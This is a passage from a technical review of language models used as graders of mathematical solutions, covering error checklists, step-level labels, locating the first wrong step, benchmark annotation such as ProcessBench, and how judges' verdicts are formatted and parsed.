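Strictness does not explain everything, though, because the checklist helped models catch more flawed solutions with few or no extra false rejections. When grading whole solutions, o1-mini caught seven more flawed ones and wrongly rejected no additional correct ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 17 more and wrongly rejected three more.

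Some of this improvement may come from giving the judge the annotators' standards. The checklist closely follows the categories that the annotators used to classify errors, and two of those categories, logical fallacies and guessing, account for 94% of the flawed solutions. A judge might detect that a solution guesses from examples but still pass it because the answer is right, unless the prompt lists guessing as an error, as the annotators did. The gain in agreement is real and useful, but a checklist written for this dataset may be less useful to a teacher whose students make other mistakes.

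Guo and colleagues did not measure consistency between runs, so small differences mean little. Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from 75.89 to 73.68 by rejecting five fewer flawed solutions and one fewer sound one, and a second run of the same prompt might have changed as many verdicts. All four judges are models from 2024 and 2025. The results are reasonable evidence that a checklist is worth trying with a newer model, but not of how much it will help.

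### Splitting the criteria instead of the work

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), split up the rubric rather than the work being graded, and this made grading worse. In its "criteria decomposition", a model turned the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, with weights fitted to 85 synthetic examples. The study compared this method with a single prompt containing the original rubric, using GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, none of which is a reasoning model.

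Dev and colleagues tried decomposition on 235 argumentative school essays and a set of model responses to harmful requests. The error was higher than with the single rubric in all ten combinations of judge and material. For GPT-4.1, the average distance from the experts' scores, as a share of the scale, rose only from 13.4% to 13.6% on the essays but from 9.8% to 23.5% on the responses to harmful requests. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted the synthetic examples too closely. They also report a reduction of 9 to 25 percentage points for the single rubric. That figure compares these judges with weaker models that also used a single rubric, so it reflects the change of model, not of prompt.

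Another of their methods, "list of items", is closer to stepwise checking. The judge scores one required element per call as 0 or 1, and a program adds up the scores. On 48 answers to specialised biology questions, this lowered the error of the three weaker judges (from 26.3% to 15.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku) and slightly raised that of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On records of AI agents trying to order DNA online, it raised the error of all five. The biology sample is small, so the uncertainty is large, but a smaller model may well miss criteria in a long list that a larger one can handle in a single call.

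The RAND results do not contradict those of Guo and colleagues, since none of the RAND material is mathematics. An essay's quality depends on how its parts work together, so a grader can reasonably forgive a weak paragraph, whereas one invalid step makes a proof invalid. The RAND study is better evidence against assuming that more structure always helps, particularly when the structure includes estimated weights.

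### Labels for individual steps

A judge that assesses every step can also identify the type of error. *K12Vista* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses nine step labels in a test built from Chinese school exams in five subjects, including mathematics. One label is for correct steps, and the other eight are for misreading an image, misunderstanding the question, lacking the relevant knowledge, misapplying knowledge, faulty logic, hallucination, miscalculation and an incomplete answer. The judge receives a reference solution, divides the student's work into steps, and gives each step a label and a short explanation. The score is the share of steps labelled correct.

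This scoring rule is much more lenient than ParaStepVerifier's. It would give the cos 568° solution 0.6 if the judge accepted the valid step that starts from a wrong result, and 0.4 if the judge did not, while ParaStepVerifier would fail the solution in both cases.

Judges were much better at recognising correct steps than at naming errors. Li and colleagues trained a small model for this task and tested it on about 3,000 solutions that undergraduates had labelled by hand:

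| Label given by the annotators | Trained model, share matched | GPT-4o, share matched |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 94.3% | 89.2% |
| Incomplete answer | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| Miscalculation | 48.9% | 45.8% |
| Misapplied knowledge | 44.1% | 41.7% |
| Faulty logic | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Hallucination | 25.3% | 20.7% |
| Lack of relevant knowledge | 24.9% | 8.0% |

A step counts as a miss even if the judge detects the error but chooses a different label, so the low figures do not mean that the judges passed most of the wrong steps. The labels also overlap. The false identity in the cos 568° solution misapplies a formula, contradicts a known fact (part of the definition of hallucination) and could reflect a lack of knowledge. These labels may help a teacher see where a class is struggling, but the verdict on a solution depends mostly on telling correct steps from incorrect ones.

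An evaluation can get even that distinction wrong in ways the score doesn't show. In one example from Li and colleagues, points M and N lie on edges AC and PC of triangle PAC, line MN is parallel to a plane containing PA, and CM:MA is 1:4. The student's second step correctly applies the same ratio to PC, since MN is parallel to PA, but the evaluation marks the step as misapplied knowledge on the grounds that the student gave no valid justification. The mistake is in the third step, where the student confuses the part NP with the whole edge PC. The student's answer of 1:5 is wrong (the right one is 1:4), so a pass/fail verdict would be correct, but the step score is too low and the feedback would send the student to the wrong step.

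*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* starts from the errors rather than the steps. For each problem, GPT-5 compares right and wrong solutions and writes a short list of items. SUGGEST items describe expected steps, PITFALL items likely mistakes, and BONUS items especially good ideas. For example, one problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). The quick method is to multiply the two equations, and one PITFALL item is forgetting the 2 that appears in the product. The judge reads the whole solution in one call and reports, for each item, whether it applies and at which step. A scoring program has to count "true" as good for a SUGGEST item and bad for a PITFALL item.

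These lists are a kind of problem-specific marking scheme, and they are far more concrete than an entry such as "logical fallacies". The judge, the open model GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with human annotators on whether an item applied in 89.3% of 664 cases, with a kappa of 0.76 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). When both named a specific step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. Over ten repeated gradings of ten solutions, the judge's decisions on the items matched 98.3% of the time. Its step numbers matched 99.7% of the time, much more often than they matched the annotators' step numbers.

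Failing to satisfy a SUGGEST item is not an error. Solutions with a correct final answer satisfied only 74.2% of these items, presumably in part because the students' models used other methods. Only the PITFALL items resemble an error checklist. The judge found those mistakes in 2.5% of cases when the final answer was right and 24.2% when it was wrong.

### How small error rates add up

A rule that fails a solution for one bad step needs a judge that almost never faults a good one. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct step with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, it rejects a sound solution of n steps with probability

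1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False rejections per step | Sound 5-step solutions rejected | Sound 10-step solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 5.67% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

The 5.67% comes from the trained K12Vista judge, which recognised 94.33% of correct steps. At this rate, it would fail 44% of sound ten-step solutions. To keep that share below 5%, it could wrongly reject only about one correct step in 200.

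Independence is a strong assumption. The judge would fail as few as 5.67% of the sound solutions if its false rejections all fell in the same few solutions, and 56.7% if no two fell in the same one. In the ParaStepVerifier results, Gemini 2.0 Flash with the checklist rejected 26 sound solutions when it graded step by step and 28 when it graded them whole. These counts suggest that false rejections cluster to some extent, or that whole-solution grading has the same problem, since a judge that reads the whole solution also has many places to find fault and is also told to fail a solution for any error.

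The rule affects flawed solutions too. Suppose a judge flags the one real error in a ten-step solution half the time, and wrongly flags each of the other nine steps 5% of the time. It will reject the solution 1 − 0.5 × 0.95⁹, or 68%, of the time. Flaw-detection F1 counts all of these rejections as successes, including those where the judge missed the real error and flagged a correct step. Separate calls can therefore raise the score without making the judge better at finding errors. This may have happened with QwQ-32B.

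One remedy is to have a second check confirm an objection before it counts. In a hypothetical example, if the second check threw out 80% of the false objections, the false-objection rate would fall from 5.67% to 1.1% per step, and the judge would reject about 11% of sound ten-step solutions instead of 44%. However, the second check would also sometimes throw out an objection to a real error.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that looks for errors at several levels of detail but rejects a solution only when an independent validation confirms an error. The judge sees the full problem and solution at every level, because a step can look unjustified without the steps before it. The checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) also has a confirmation stage. On 21 research-level proofs, it caught all 10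 invalid ones and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones, while three simpler pipelines repeatedly accepted some of the invalid proofs.

Confirming a reported error with a second check cannot settle a disagreement about standards. One of the valid proofs that the strict checker faulted inverted the entries of a matrix one by one, which fails if a diagonal entry is zero, and the stated conditions allowed zeros. The human expert had accepted the step because diagonal entries are positive in typical applications, although this convention is not stated in the proof. A second strict judge would probably raise the same objection.

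Separate checks can also miss errors that do not belong to any one step. A proof may omit a case, change the meaning of a symbol, or prove something slightly different from what the problem asked, even though each part looks sound. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system in which many AI agents work on research problems, therefore follows its local reviews with several independent reviews of the complete proof. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, no matter how many reviewers have approved it.

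## Finding the first wrong step

Most errors, though not all, belong to a single step, and many prompts ask the judge to name that step. For a problem P and a solution with steps s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, the judge returns one index i in {−1, 0, 1, …, n − 1}. An index of 0 or more means that sᵢ contains the earliest error, and −1 means that every step is correct. The index also gives a verdict on the solution, since any value other than −1 rejects it. To correctly locate the first error at sᵢ, the judge has to accept every earlier step and reject sᵢ, but it does not have to assess later steps.

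In the cos 568° solution, the first wrong step has index 2. The equation in the next step, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true but useless, because cos 568° equals neither side. Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error because of steps like this one. Their example is a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does correct algebra with the 2.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a motivation from logic in *CLIFF*. An implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so checking what follows from a false statement in a solution may not reveal much. They use this as a design principle for training models and say it is not a proof.

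Models trained to reason at length often make a mistake, notice it and recover, but the index of the first wrong step doesn't record the recovery. *AURORA* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) criticises ProcessBench for this reason and labels every step instead. Labelling every step requires deciding how to label steps that carry forward an earlier error.

### Two rules for carried-forward errors

Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge to produce training data for a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps. The judge returns a list with a 1 for each correct step and a 0 for each incorrect one. If a step is wrong because of an error in the previous step, the prompt requires a 0 "even if the deduction or calculation in step i itself is technically correct". Theron's prompt of October 2026 instead forbids the judge from faulting a step for starting from a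 wrong result if the step's own reasoning is valid.

Applied to the cos 568° solution, the two rules give these outputs:

| Output | Carried-forward steps are wrong | Carried-forward steps are not errors |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| First wrong step, counted from 0 | 2 | 2 |
| List of step labels | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Number of wrong steps | 3 | 1 |
| Share of correct steps | 40% | 80% |

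Under a literal reading of Theron's rule, even the last step is correct, because n = 28 follows from cos n° = cos 28°. A grader who wants to mark the wrong answer as an error has to add an exception, which lowers the share of correct steps to 60%.

Both rules give the same first wrong step if the judge catches the false identity, but they differ if it doesn't. Suppose the judge overlooks step 2 but has a reference solution showing that the answer is 152. Under Tan and colleagues' rule, it can fault the last step and return 4, which is the wrong location but still rejects the solution. Under Theron's rule, it must find the source of the error or return −1 even though the answer contradicts the reference. Theron's judge did the latter for 32 of roughly 1,820 solutions with wrong answers, though the data don't link those cases to the rule.

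A mismatch between the prompt and the expert labels does more damage. If the experts marked steps 2, 3 and 4 wrong and the judge reports only step 2, it is credited with finding one of three wrong steps, even if it analyzed the solution correctly. If the experts marked only step 2 and the judge reports all three, two of its reports count as false alarms. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, found a similar problem on Hard2Verify, a benchmark whose prompt also counts carried-forward errors as wrong. A judge shown only the problem and a single step had lower precision and recall than one shown the whole solution. Part of the loss was unavoidable, because a judge cannot know that a step inherits an error it has never seen.

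Tan and colleagues' rule checks whether the solution is still heading for the right answer, while Theron's prompt is meant to find where somebody made a mistake. Theron needs both, because once the prompt finds the mistake, the analysis counts every step from that point on as off track. A marking scheme that gives credit for correct follow-through needs Theron's rule, since Tan and colleagues' rule would deny credit to every step after a mistake.

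Another rule in Han and colleagues' prompt does change which step counts as the first wrong one. The judge must not flag a failed attempt that the student later corrects, or a minor slip that doesn't affect later steps. If a student writes 7 × 8 = 54 in step 1 and replaces it with 56 in step 2, a judge that looks for the earliest incorrect statement returns 1, but a judge with Han and colleagues' prompt returns −1. This rule probably matters more than the one for carried-forward errors when grading solutions by reasoning models, which often correct themselves. If a prompt asks only for "the earliest error", the judge may flag these errors on one run and ignore them on the next.

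### Where one step ends and the next begins

Naming the right step is easier when the steps are long. To make the steps in ProcessBench more even in length, Zheng and colleagues replaced all line breaks with spaces and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new paragraph breaks without changing the text. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers removed solutions whose final answer changed. In one example, about the foci of an ellipse, the reformatting turned a string of fragments, some just a formula, into four paragraphs that each contain a complete piece of reasoning.

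Tan and colleagues used the same model to split solutions wherever the argument reached an intermediate conclusion. The model returned the steps in a machine-readable format so that a program could check that no text had changed. This method failed on the longest solutions, some of which had hundreds of steps. For those, they used the original paragraph breaks and merged every five paragraphs into one step. Even so, these solutions averaged 19.1 steps, compared with 9.3 for ordinary ones.

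Han and colleagues number sentences, a much finer scale than the paragraphs ProcessBench uses. In one printed example, the splitter cut the numbers off a numbered list, so sentence 3 is just "2." and sentence 15 is just "3.". A judge that is two sentences away from the human label may therefore have missed by one sentence and a list number. Exact agreement is harder to reach on these sentences than on ProcessBench paragraphs, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

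### How ProcessBench was made

The 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench answer problems from four public test sets: 400 from GSM8K, 1,000 from MATH, and 1,000 each from the olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated them. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers from each source, to keep flawed and sound reasoning roughly in balance. On the harder problems, flawed solutions still outnumbered sound ones because so many solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

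The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. Their instructions list four kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, meaning a misunderstanding of the problem or of a concept
- completeness errors, where a necessary condition or justification is missing

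The list is not exhaustive, and the annotators marked only the position of the error, not its type. Even these experts hesitated over olympiad problems they were unsure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues also gave them reference solutions.

Three annotators reviewed each solution, and if they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed. They also discarded the under 1% in which the final answer was wrong but the annotators had found no error.

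| Source of the problems | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions | First three annotators agreed, flawed | First three annotators agreed, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement is lower on flawed solutions partly because two people who both think a solution is wrong may still choose different steps as the first error, while two people who think it is correct both return −1.

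### How accurate a judge can be

On more than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, then, three experts with the reference solution in front of them did not all name the same step. This limits what a location score can mean, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of the limit. When the first three annotators agreed, all of them matched the final label. When it took four, 75% did, and when it took five, 60% did. For the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the average is

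0.478 × 100% + 0.256 × 75% + 0.266 × 60% ≈ 83%

so a typical annotator matched the final label on about 83% of them. The same sum gives 94% for the correct solutions. These estimates flatter the annotators. The label is made out of their own votes, the last person to vote always agrees with it, and the solutions on which they disagreed most are no longer in the set.

A judge can score higher than 83% because it only has to match the majority, and one careful reader may do that better than the average panel member. The real limit on the score is the share of wrong labels, which nobody knows. Zheng and colleagues expect some wrong labels among the olympiad problems. Suppose the only wrong labels are one in ten of those from four annotators and one in five of those from five. A perfect judge would then score about 92% on the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, and a judge that scored 97% would be repeating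 some of the experts' mistakes.

Of the 759 flawed solutions for Omni-MATH, 259 reach the right final answer. These are a particular worry because whether they contain an error at all can depend on how much justification the reader demands, whereas a wrong final answer guarantees an error somewhere. A judge slightly more lenient than the annotators about missing justification would lose points on these solutions without having misread any mathematics.

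Planting errors in correct solutions may avoid some of the disagreement, since whoever plants an error knows where it is. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o alter correct solutions in this way, producing 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged more than 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable, so several percent of the labels may still be doubtful. People who took the test scored 83.8, and the best model of early 2025, Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8. People may have fallen short of a perfect score partly because PRMBench also penalises redundant steps, which ProcessBench would accept as long as they are true.

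### Scores since 2024

The table gives balanced F1 on ProcessBench for some of the judges Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024. The last row applies the estimate above to a typical annotator.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.9 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
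| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| Typical annotator (estimate) | 94 | 92 | 90 | 88 |

The open models benefited from majority voting over eight runs, while GPT-4o and o1-mini ran once. The two models that reason at length before responding, QwQ and o1-mini, scored highest. By this estimate, o1-mini was within six points of a typical annotator on every subset.

Process reward models did badly at first, with the best averaging 42.1 over the four subsets. Zheng and colleagues blame the training data. Math-Shepherd, for instance, rates a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the right final answer, but models often reach right answers through wrong steps. A model of the same size that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels averaged 56.5. By early 2025, small process reward models had passed GPT-4o's 2024 average of 61.9. Tan and colleagues report averages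 of 73.5 for one from the Qwen team and 74.3 for their own.

In a newer test, Theron gave Claude Opus 5.5 an even mix of GSM8K and MATH items. It located the first wrong step exactly in 85 of 100, well above the 60% minimum Theron had set in advance. This is surprisingly close to what o1-mini achieved in 2024 without the reference solution that Opus had. On flawed solutions, o1-mini found the exact step in 88.9% of the GSM8K items and 83.5% of the MATH items, or 86% on an even mix. The estimate for a typical annotator on the same mix is about 89%.

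With 100 flawed solutions, the uncertainty runs from about 77% to 91%, so Opus could be several points better or worse than o1-mini, and the similar scores do not show that judges have stopped improving. They do suggest that the easier half of ProcessBench no longer separates good judges from very good ones. Nine of the 15 misses were off by a single step, as one would expect if the judge and the annotators found the same error but disagreed about where it began. Someone would have to read the 15 cases to confirm that. The olympiad half would be a better test of a current model, provided the tester also reads the disagreements and does not assume the label is right.

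Theron also checked 30 solutions from the main experiment by hand, without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge on the exact step in 28 and to within one step in 29. Agreement was higher than on ProcessBench, possibly because Theron wrote the prompt and so applied the same definition of an error. All 30 solutions had wrong final answers, so the check tests how well the judge locates errors but not how often it rejects correct solutions. The only evidence on false rejections comes from ProcessBench, where the judge passed 97 of 100 correct solutions.

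### Near misses and nested locations

Counting answers within one step of the error as correct is too lenient on short solutions. If errors were spread evenly over five steps, a judge that always named the third step would be exactly right 20% of the time and within one step 60% of the time, without reading the solution. Flawed GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench average 5.3 steps, and most of their errors fall in the first four. The 94% for Opus 5.5 is well above what such guessing would produce, but 65% on the same material would be little evidence that a judge can locate errors.

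Research papers have no numbered steps, and their results can be nested, as when a theorem's proof contains a claim with its own proof. Barkallah and colleagues had to handle this nesting in ArxivMathGradingBench, which they built from mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error and said where it was. The judge reads the uncorrected version and lists the errors it finds. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then decides whether each reported location matches the one the authors gave. The strict rule accepts only the same result the authors identified, while the inclusive rule also accepts a location inside that result.

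| Judge's location, when the authors corrected Theorem 2.1 | Strict | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.1 | Match | Match |
| An equation cited as part of Theorem 2.1 | Match | Match |
| Claim 2.2, inside the proof of Theorem 2.1 | No match | Match |
| Theorem 2.4, which relies on Theorem 2.1 | No match | No match |

The last row is another case of a carried-forward error. A theorem that inherits a flaw does not count as the flaw's location, even if the judge discusses Theorem 2.1 at length in its explanation.

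The strict rule penalises a judge for locating an error more precisely than the authors did, such as naming Claim 2.2 when they wrote "Theorem 2.1". The inclusive rule gives credit to a judge that objects to Claim 2.2 when the real error was in Claim 2.3 of the same proof. Barkallah and colleagues prefer the inclusive rule and use it for their main results. Their method rewrites a proof as short self-contained modules and checks each one. It beat a single call under both rules, and by more under the strict one. The comparison of the two rules covers 35 papers. The size of the whole benchmark is unclear, since the main text gives 100 papers with 109 known errors and an appendix gives 35 papers.

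The scores are low by ProcessBench standards. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs. Both reported several errors per paper that were not on the authors' list, but some of these may be real, because the list includes only errors the authors noticed and disclosed.

A matching location does not prove that the judge found the right error, so Barkallah and colleagues built a second, much smaller test in which the reason has to match too. It has 16 research-level proofs written by AI systems, with 24 errors that expert referees had described in their reports. GPT-5.5 found 54% of these errors in a single call and 66% with the modular method, a difference of about three errors. Precision was almost the same (76% and 77%).

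### Distance from the human label

Han and colleagues use the location of the first mistake in a training method called Cliff. A stronger model acts as the judge and finds the first mistake in each failed attempt by a student model. Training then penalises the text from that point on more heavily than the text before it. They also measure how many sentences lie between the judge's location and a human expert's.

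To test whether the judges were good enough for this, the researchers took 50 solutions with right answers and 50 with wrong answers. Experts followed the same instructions as the judges and marked the first mistake in each solution with a wrong answer. Each judge either solved the problem first and used its own solution as the reference, or received a correct reference solution.

| Judge | Reference solution | Average distance in sentences | Within one sentence |
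|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Its own | 3.00 | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | Correct one supplied | 3.30 | 57% |
| Gemma3-27B | Its own | 4.52 | 39% |
| Gemma3-27B | Correct one supplied | 3.77 | 52% |
| Unnamed frontier model | Its own | 1.23 | 82% |
| Unnamed frontier model | Correct one supplied | 1.21 | 80% |

Qwen3-32B, using its own solutions, was off by an average of 3.00 sentences. It was within one sentence in 68% of cases, so the other 32% must have been between seven and nine sentences off on average. A judge that was always exactly three sentences off would have the same average but be much less useful, because it would never come within one sentence of the right place.

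Han and colleagues conclude that a correct reference solution helps models locate the first error more accurately. In their results, Gemma3-27B improved, but Qwen3-32B got worse and the frontier model hardly changed. With only 50 flawed solutions, shifts of this size could easily be due to chance. A deliberately wrong reference, however, moved all three models' answers further from the experts'.

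The judges' verdicts agreed with those of a program that compares final answers in 86% to 93% of cases when the reference was the judge's own or a correct one. Nearly all the disagreements went in one direction, but the paper is inconsistent about which. It defines them as flawed solutions that the judge passed, but explains them as solutions with right answers that the judge rejected, sometimes with good reason. The explanation fits the numbers better, because Gemma3-27B's count of these disagreements rose to 44 out of a possible 50 when the reference was wrong, as would happen if the judge were rejecting correct answers for not matching the reference.

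One of the printed cases shows such a rejection. The problem asks how many three-digit numbers have an odd number of even digits. The solution allows five even digits in the hundreds place, although zero cannot go there, so it gets 125 instead of 100. It then makes the opposite mistake with odd hundreds digits, and the errors cancel to give the correct answer of 450. Qwen3-32B marked the first 125 as wrong, despite a prompt stating that a solution with a matching answer is almost always correct.

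### Does naming the step improve the verdict?

Having to name a wrong step might well make a judge more careful, because it can no longer reject a solution for a general lack of rigour. But the requirement could also backfire if a judge that has already decided to reject a solution picks the least convincing of several sound steps.

It is plausible that a location field may improve the verdict, but none of this work directly supports the idea. A controlled test would give the same judge the same solutions, adding or removing only the location field, and count false acceptances and false rejections. Zheng, Tan, Han, Barkallah, Theron and their colleagues require their judges to identify wrong steps or passages in every condition, so they have no condition without the field for comparison. Guo and colleagues' whole-solution prompts don't provide a comparison either, because none of them includes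 a location field.

Han and colleagues' training experiments come closest to a comparison. With the frontier model as teacher, a small Qwen3 model averaged 62.4% on four mathematics benchmarks when training used only the teacher's verdict on each attempt, and 65.7% when it also used the location of the first mistake. The location evidently adds useful information to the verdict. But the experiments compare two ways of using a judge's output, and the verdicts may have been equally accurate in both.

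The position of the location field in the report should also matter. If the judge writes the location after the verdict, the location can't influence the verdict, and any benefit has to come from the analysis that precedes them. Han and colleagues' prompt has the judge go through the sentences of a solution with a wrong answer and stop at the first one that is clearly wrong, before it fills in either field. A proper test would have to separate the effect of this sentence-by-sentence check from the effect of the location field.

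Even if the field doesn't improve the verdict, it makes a rejection much easier to check, because a person can start with one step instead of rereading the whole solution, provided the step number is right. Theron's judge returned a number beyond the end of the solution for 3 of the 3,873 solutions it graded in the main experiment. Those errors are easy to spot, but a miscounted number within the solution is harder to notice. Han and colleagues' prompt asks for the text of the wrong sentence along with its number, so a program can check that the two match.

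## How the verdict is written and read

A program has to extract the verdict from the judge's response before it can store a grade, and this step can go wrong even when the judge has assessed the solution correctly. Researchers have studied this step mostly outside mathematics, on tasks such as comparing chat responses or checking code for security flaws. The main exception is U-MATH, whose judges grade solutions to university-level problems.

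### Four forms of the same verdict

Suppose a judge has found the false identity in the cos 568° solution. It could report the result in any of these forms:

| Form | End of the response | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Step 2 uses a false identity, so 28 cannot be right." | The program finds no label |
| Bracketed label | `[incorrect]` | The label is missing, or there are two |
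| JSON requested in the prompt | `{"analysis": "Step 2 uses a false identity.", "verdict": "incorrect", "first_wrong_step": 2}` | One misplaced character makes the object unreadable |
| JSON enforced by a schema | The same object | `{"analysis": "", "verdict": "correct", "first_wrong_step": 7}` is just as valid |

When a verdict is written in free text, a program can only search for words. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small and large judges, tries six patterns in turn. It looks for a boxed label, a bold label, a line such as "verdict: …", a one-word reply and a phrase such as "the solution is …". If it finds none of these, it takes the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the response. If a judge ended with "step 2 is incorrect, although steps 0 and 1 are correct", the parser would record the solution as correct.

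A bracketed label is easier to find, but the judge can leave it out, write two conflicting ones or copy the template without choosing. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges that compare two responses, treats all of these as invalid and never infers a verdict from free text. This rule avoids guessing but loses some verdicts that a person could read.

A JSON object holds several named fields, which suits a report with a verdict and a step number, but mathematical notation fits badly into it. JSON reserves the backslash for special characters, so unless the judge doubles each backslash, a formula containing `\cos` makes the whole object invalid and `\theta` turns into a tab followed by "heta". Curly braces can also cause errors. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a routine that strips any code formatting from a judge's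 response and takes the first passage in curly braces as the JSON object. In a math report, that passage might be a set such as {0, 1, 2}.

Schema enforcement prevents most syntax errors. The schema lists the fields and their permitted values, and at each step the software blocks every token that would break it. The remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1:

P(token, enforced) = P(token) / (total probability of all permitted tokens)

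Suppose a judge is about to write its label and assigns a probability of 50% to "unclear", 30% to "correct" and 20% to "incorrect" (invented figures). If the schema permits only "correct" and "incorrect", their probabilities become 60% and 40%, and the stored grade doesn't show that "unclear" was the most likely label.

Output that fits the schema can also be wrong or empty. *The Constraint Tax*, a 2026 paper on small models, describes the worrying case as "wrong answer, valid schema". *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that some judges returned empty JSON, which is harder to notice than a parsing error. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) points out that vendors also differ in how strictly they enforce a schema. A grading program should therefore check that the analysis isn't empty and that the step number exists.

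### How often judges follow the format

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested whether 37 models followed four format instructions on 15 harmless test items, regardless of whether the verdicts were right. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put the verdict in brackets and included a valid JSON object somewhere in the response. Only a few consistently returned JSON with no text around it. Results were also inconsistent when models were told to put the verdict at the end.

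Biskupski and Kleber kept the models that included valid JSON in at least 90% of their responses, which left 30 models for their main tests of safety and quality judging. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the group, sometimes omitted closing brackets or put extra spaces in field names, so they made their parser more tolerant to keep the model in the tests.

A model that judges well can still score poorly if it doesn't follow the required output format. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese recruitment benchmark, MiniMax-M3 wrote valid JSON in 298 of 872 responses (34%), compared with 98% to 100% for the other systems. A simple pattern search found exactly one verdict in each of the 872 responses, and 611 of those verdicts (70%) matched the reference. But the benchmark scores unreadable verdicts as zero, so at most 34% of the model's verdicts could earn credit.

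### A second model as reader

A second model can also extract the verdict from the judge's response. In U-MATH, Chernyshev and colleagues give the judge's evaluation to Qwen2.5 72B, which must return "Yes", "No" or "Inconclusive". The extraction prompt reserves "Inconclusive" for evaluations that are incomplete or contain no final verdict. A clear verdict still counts if it comes with disclaimers. "Inconclusive" is scored as a wrong judgment.

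The rule made no difference for GPT-4o and o3-mini, because none of their judgments were inconclusive. The two Llama 3.1 models gave inconclusive judgments more often when the prompt prescribed four steps than when it simply told them to think step by step. The share rose from 13.4% to 22.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.0% to 13.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model, whose macro-averaged F1 fell from 68.2 to 61.0.

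The published rates imply that Llama 3.1 8B, with the four-step prompt, judged about 52% of all the solutions correctly, barely better than tossing a coin. When it reached a verdict, it was right about 67% of the time. The 52% is the relevant figure for anyone using the model as it is, but the higher figure suggests that part of the problem is unfinished evaluations, which a different prompt might fix.

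A second model can reliably read a verdict when the response states one. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) compares three open models, used as readers, with a parser on responses about whether a piece of code is vulnerable. When a response had a verdict line, the readers agreed with it on a median of 96.8% to 99.9% of samples per tested model. The readers also returned a verdict on more than 99% of the roughly 5,200 responses that had no such line, and the share they marked "vulnerable" ranged from 44% to 57% across readers. Without a verdict line, the second model is probably making the judgment itself, so an explicit "Inconclusive" option like the one in U-MATH is worth having.

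### Verdicts cut off by an output limit

A verdict at the end of a response is lost if the response reaches its output limit first. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a test in which two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, compared pairs of chat responses and gave a free-text verdict after an explanation. With an output limit of 4,096 tokens, about 24% of Gemini's verdicts were unreadable, compared with almost none of Claude's.

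Explanations for this prompt normally take a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the overlong ones to the model repeating the same text in a loop, and the unusually low limit of 128 tokens to the model's internal reasoning. The 24% failure rate therefore reflects a bad configuration and is not typical of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A schema with an explanation field followed by a verdict field reduced the failures to about 0%. The reason is unclear, because a loop inside the explanation field would also reach the limit before the verdict. Ayyagari suspects that enforcing the schema makes the model less likely to loop. In the main experiments, which measure how verdicts vary between runs, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark.

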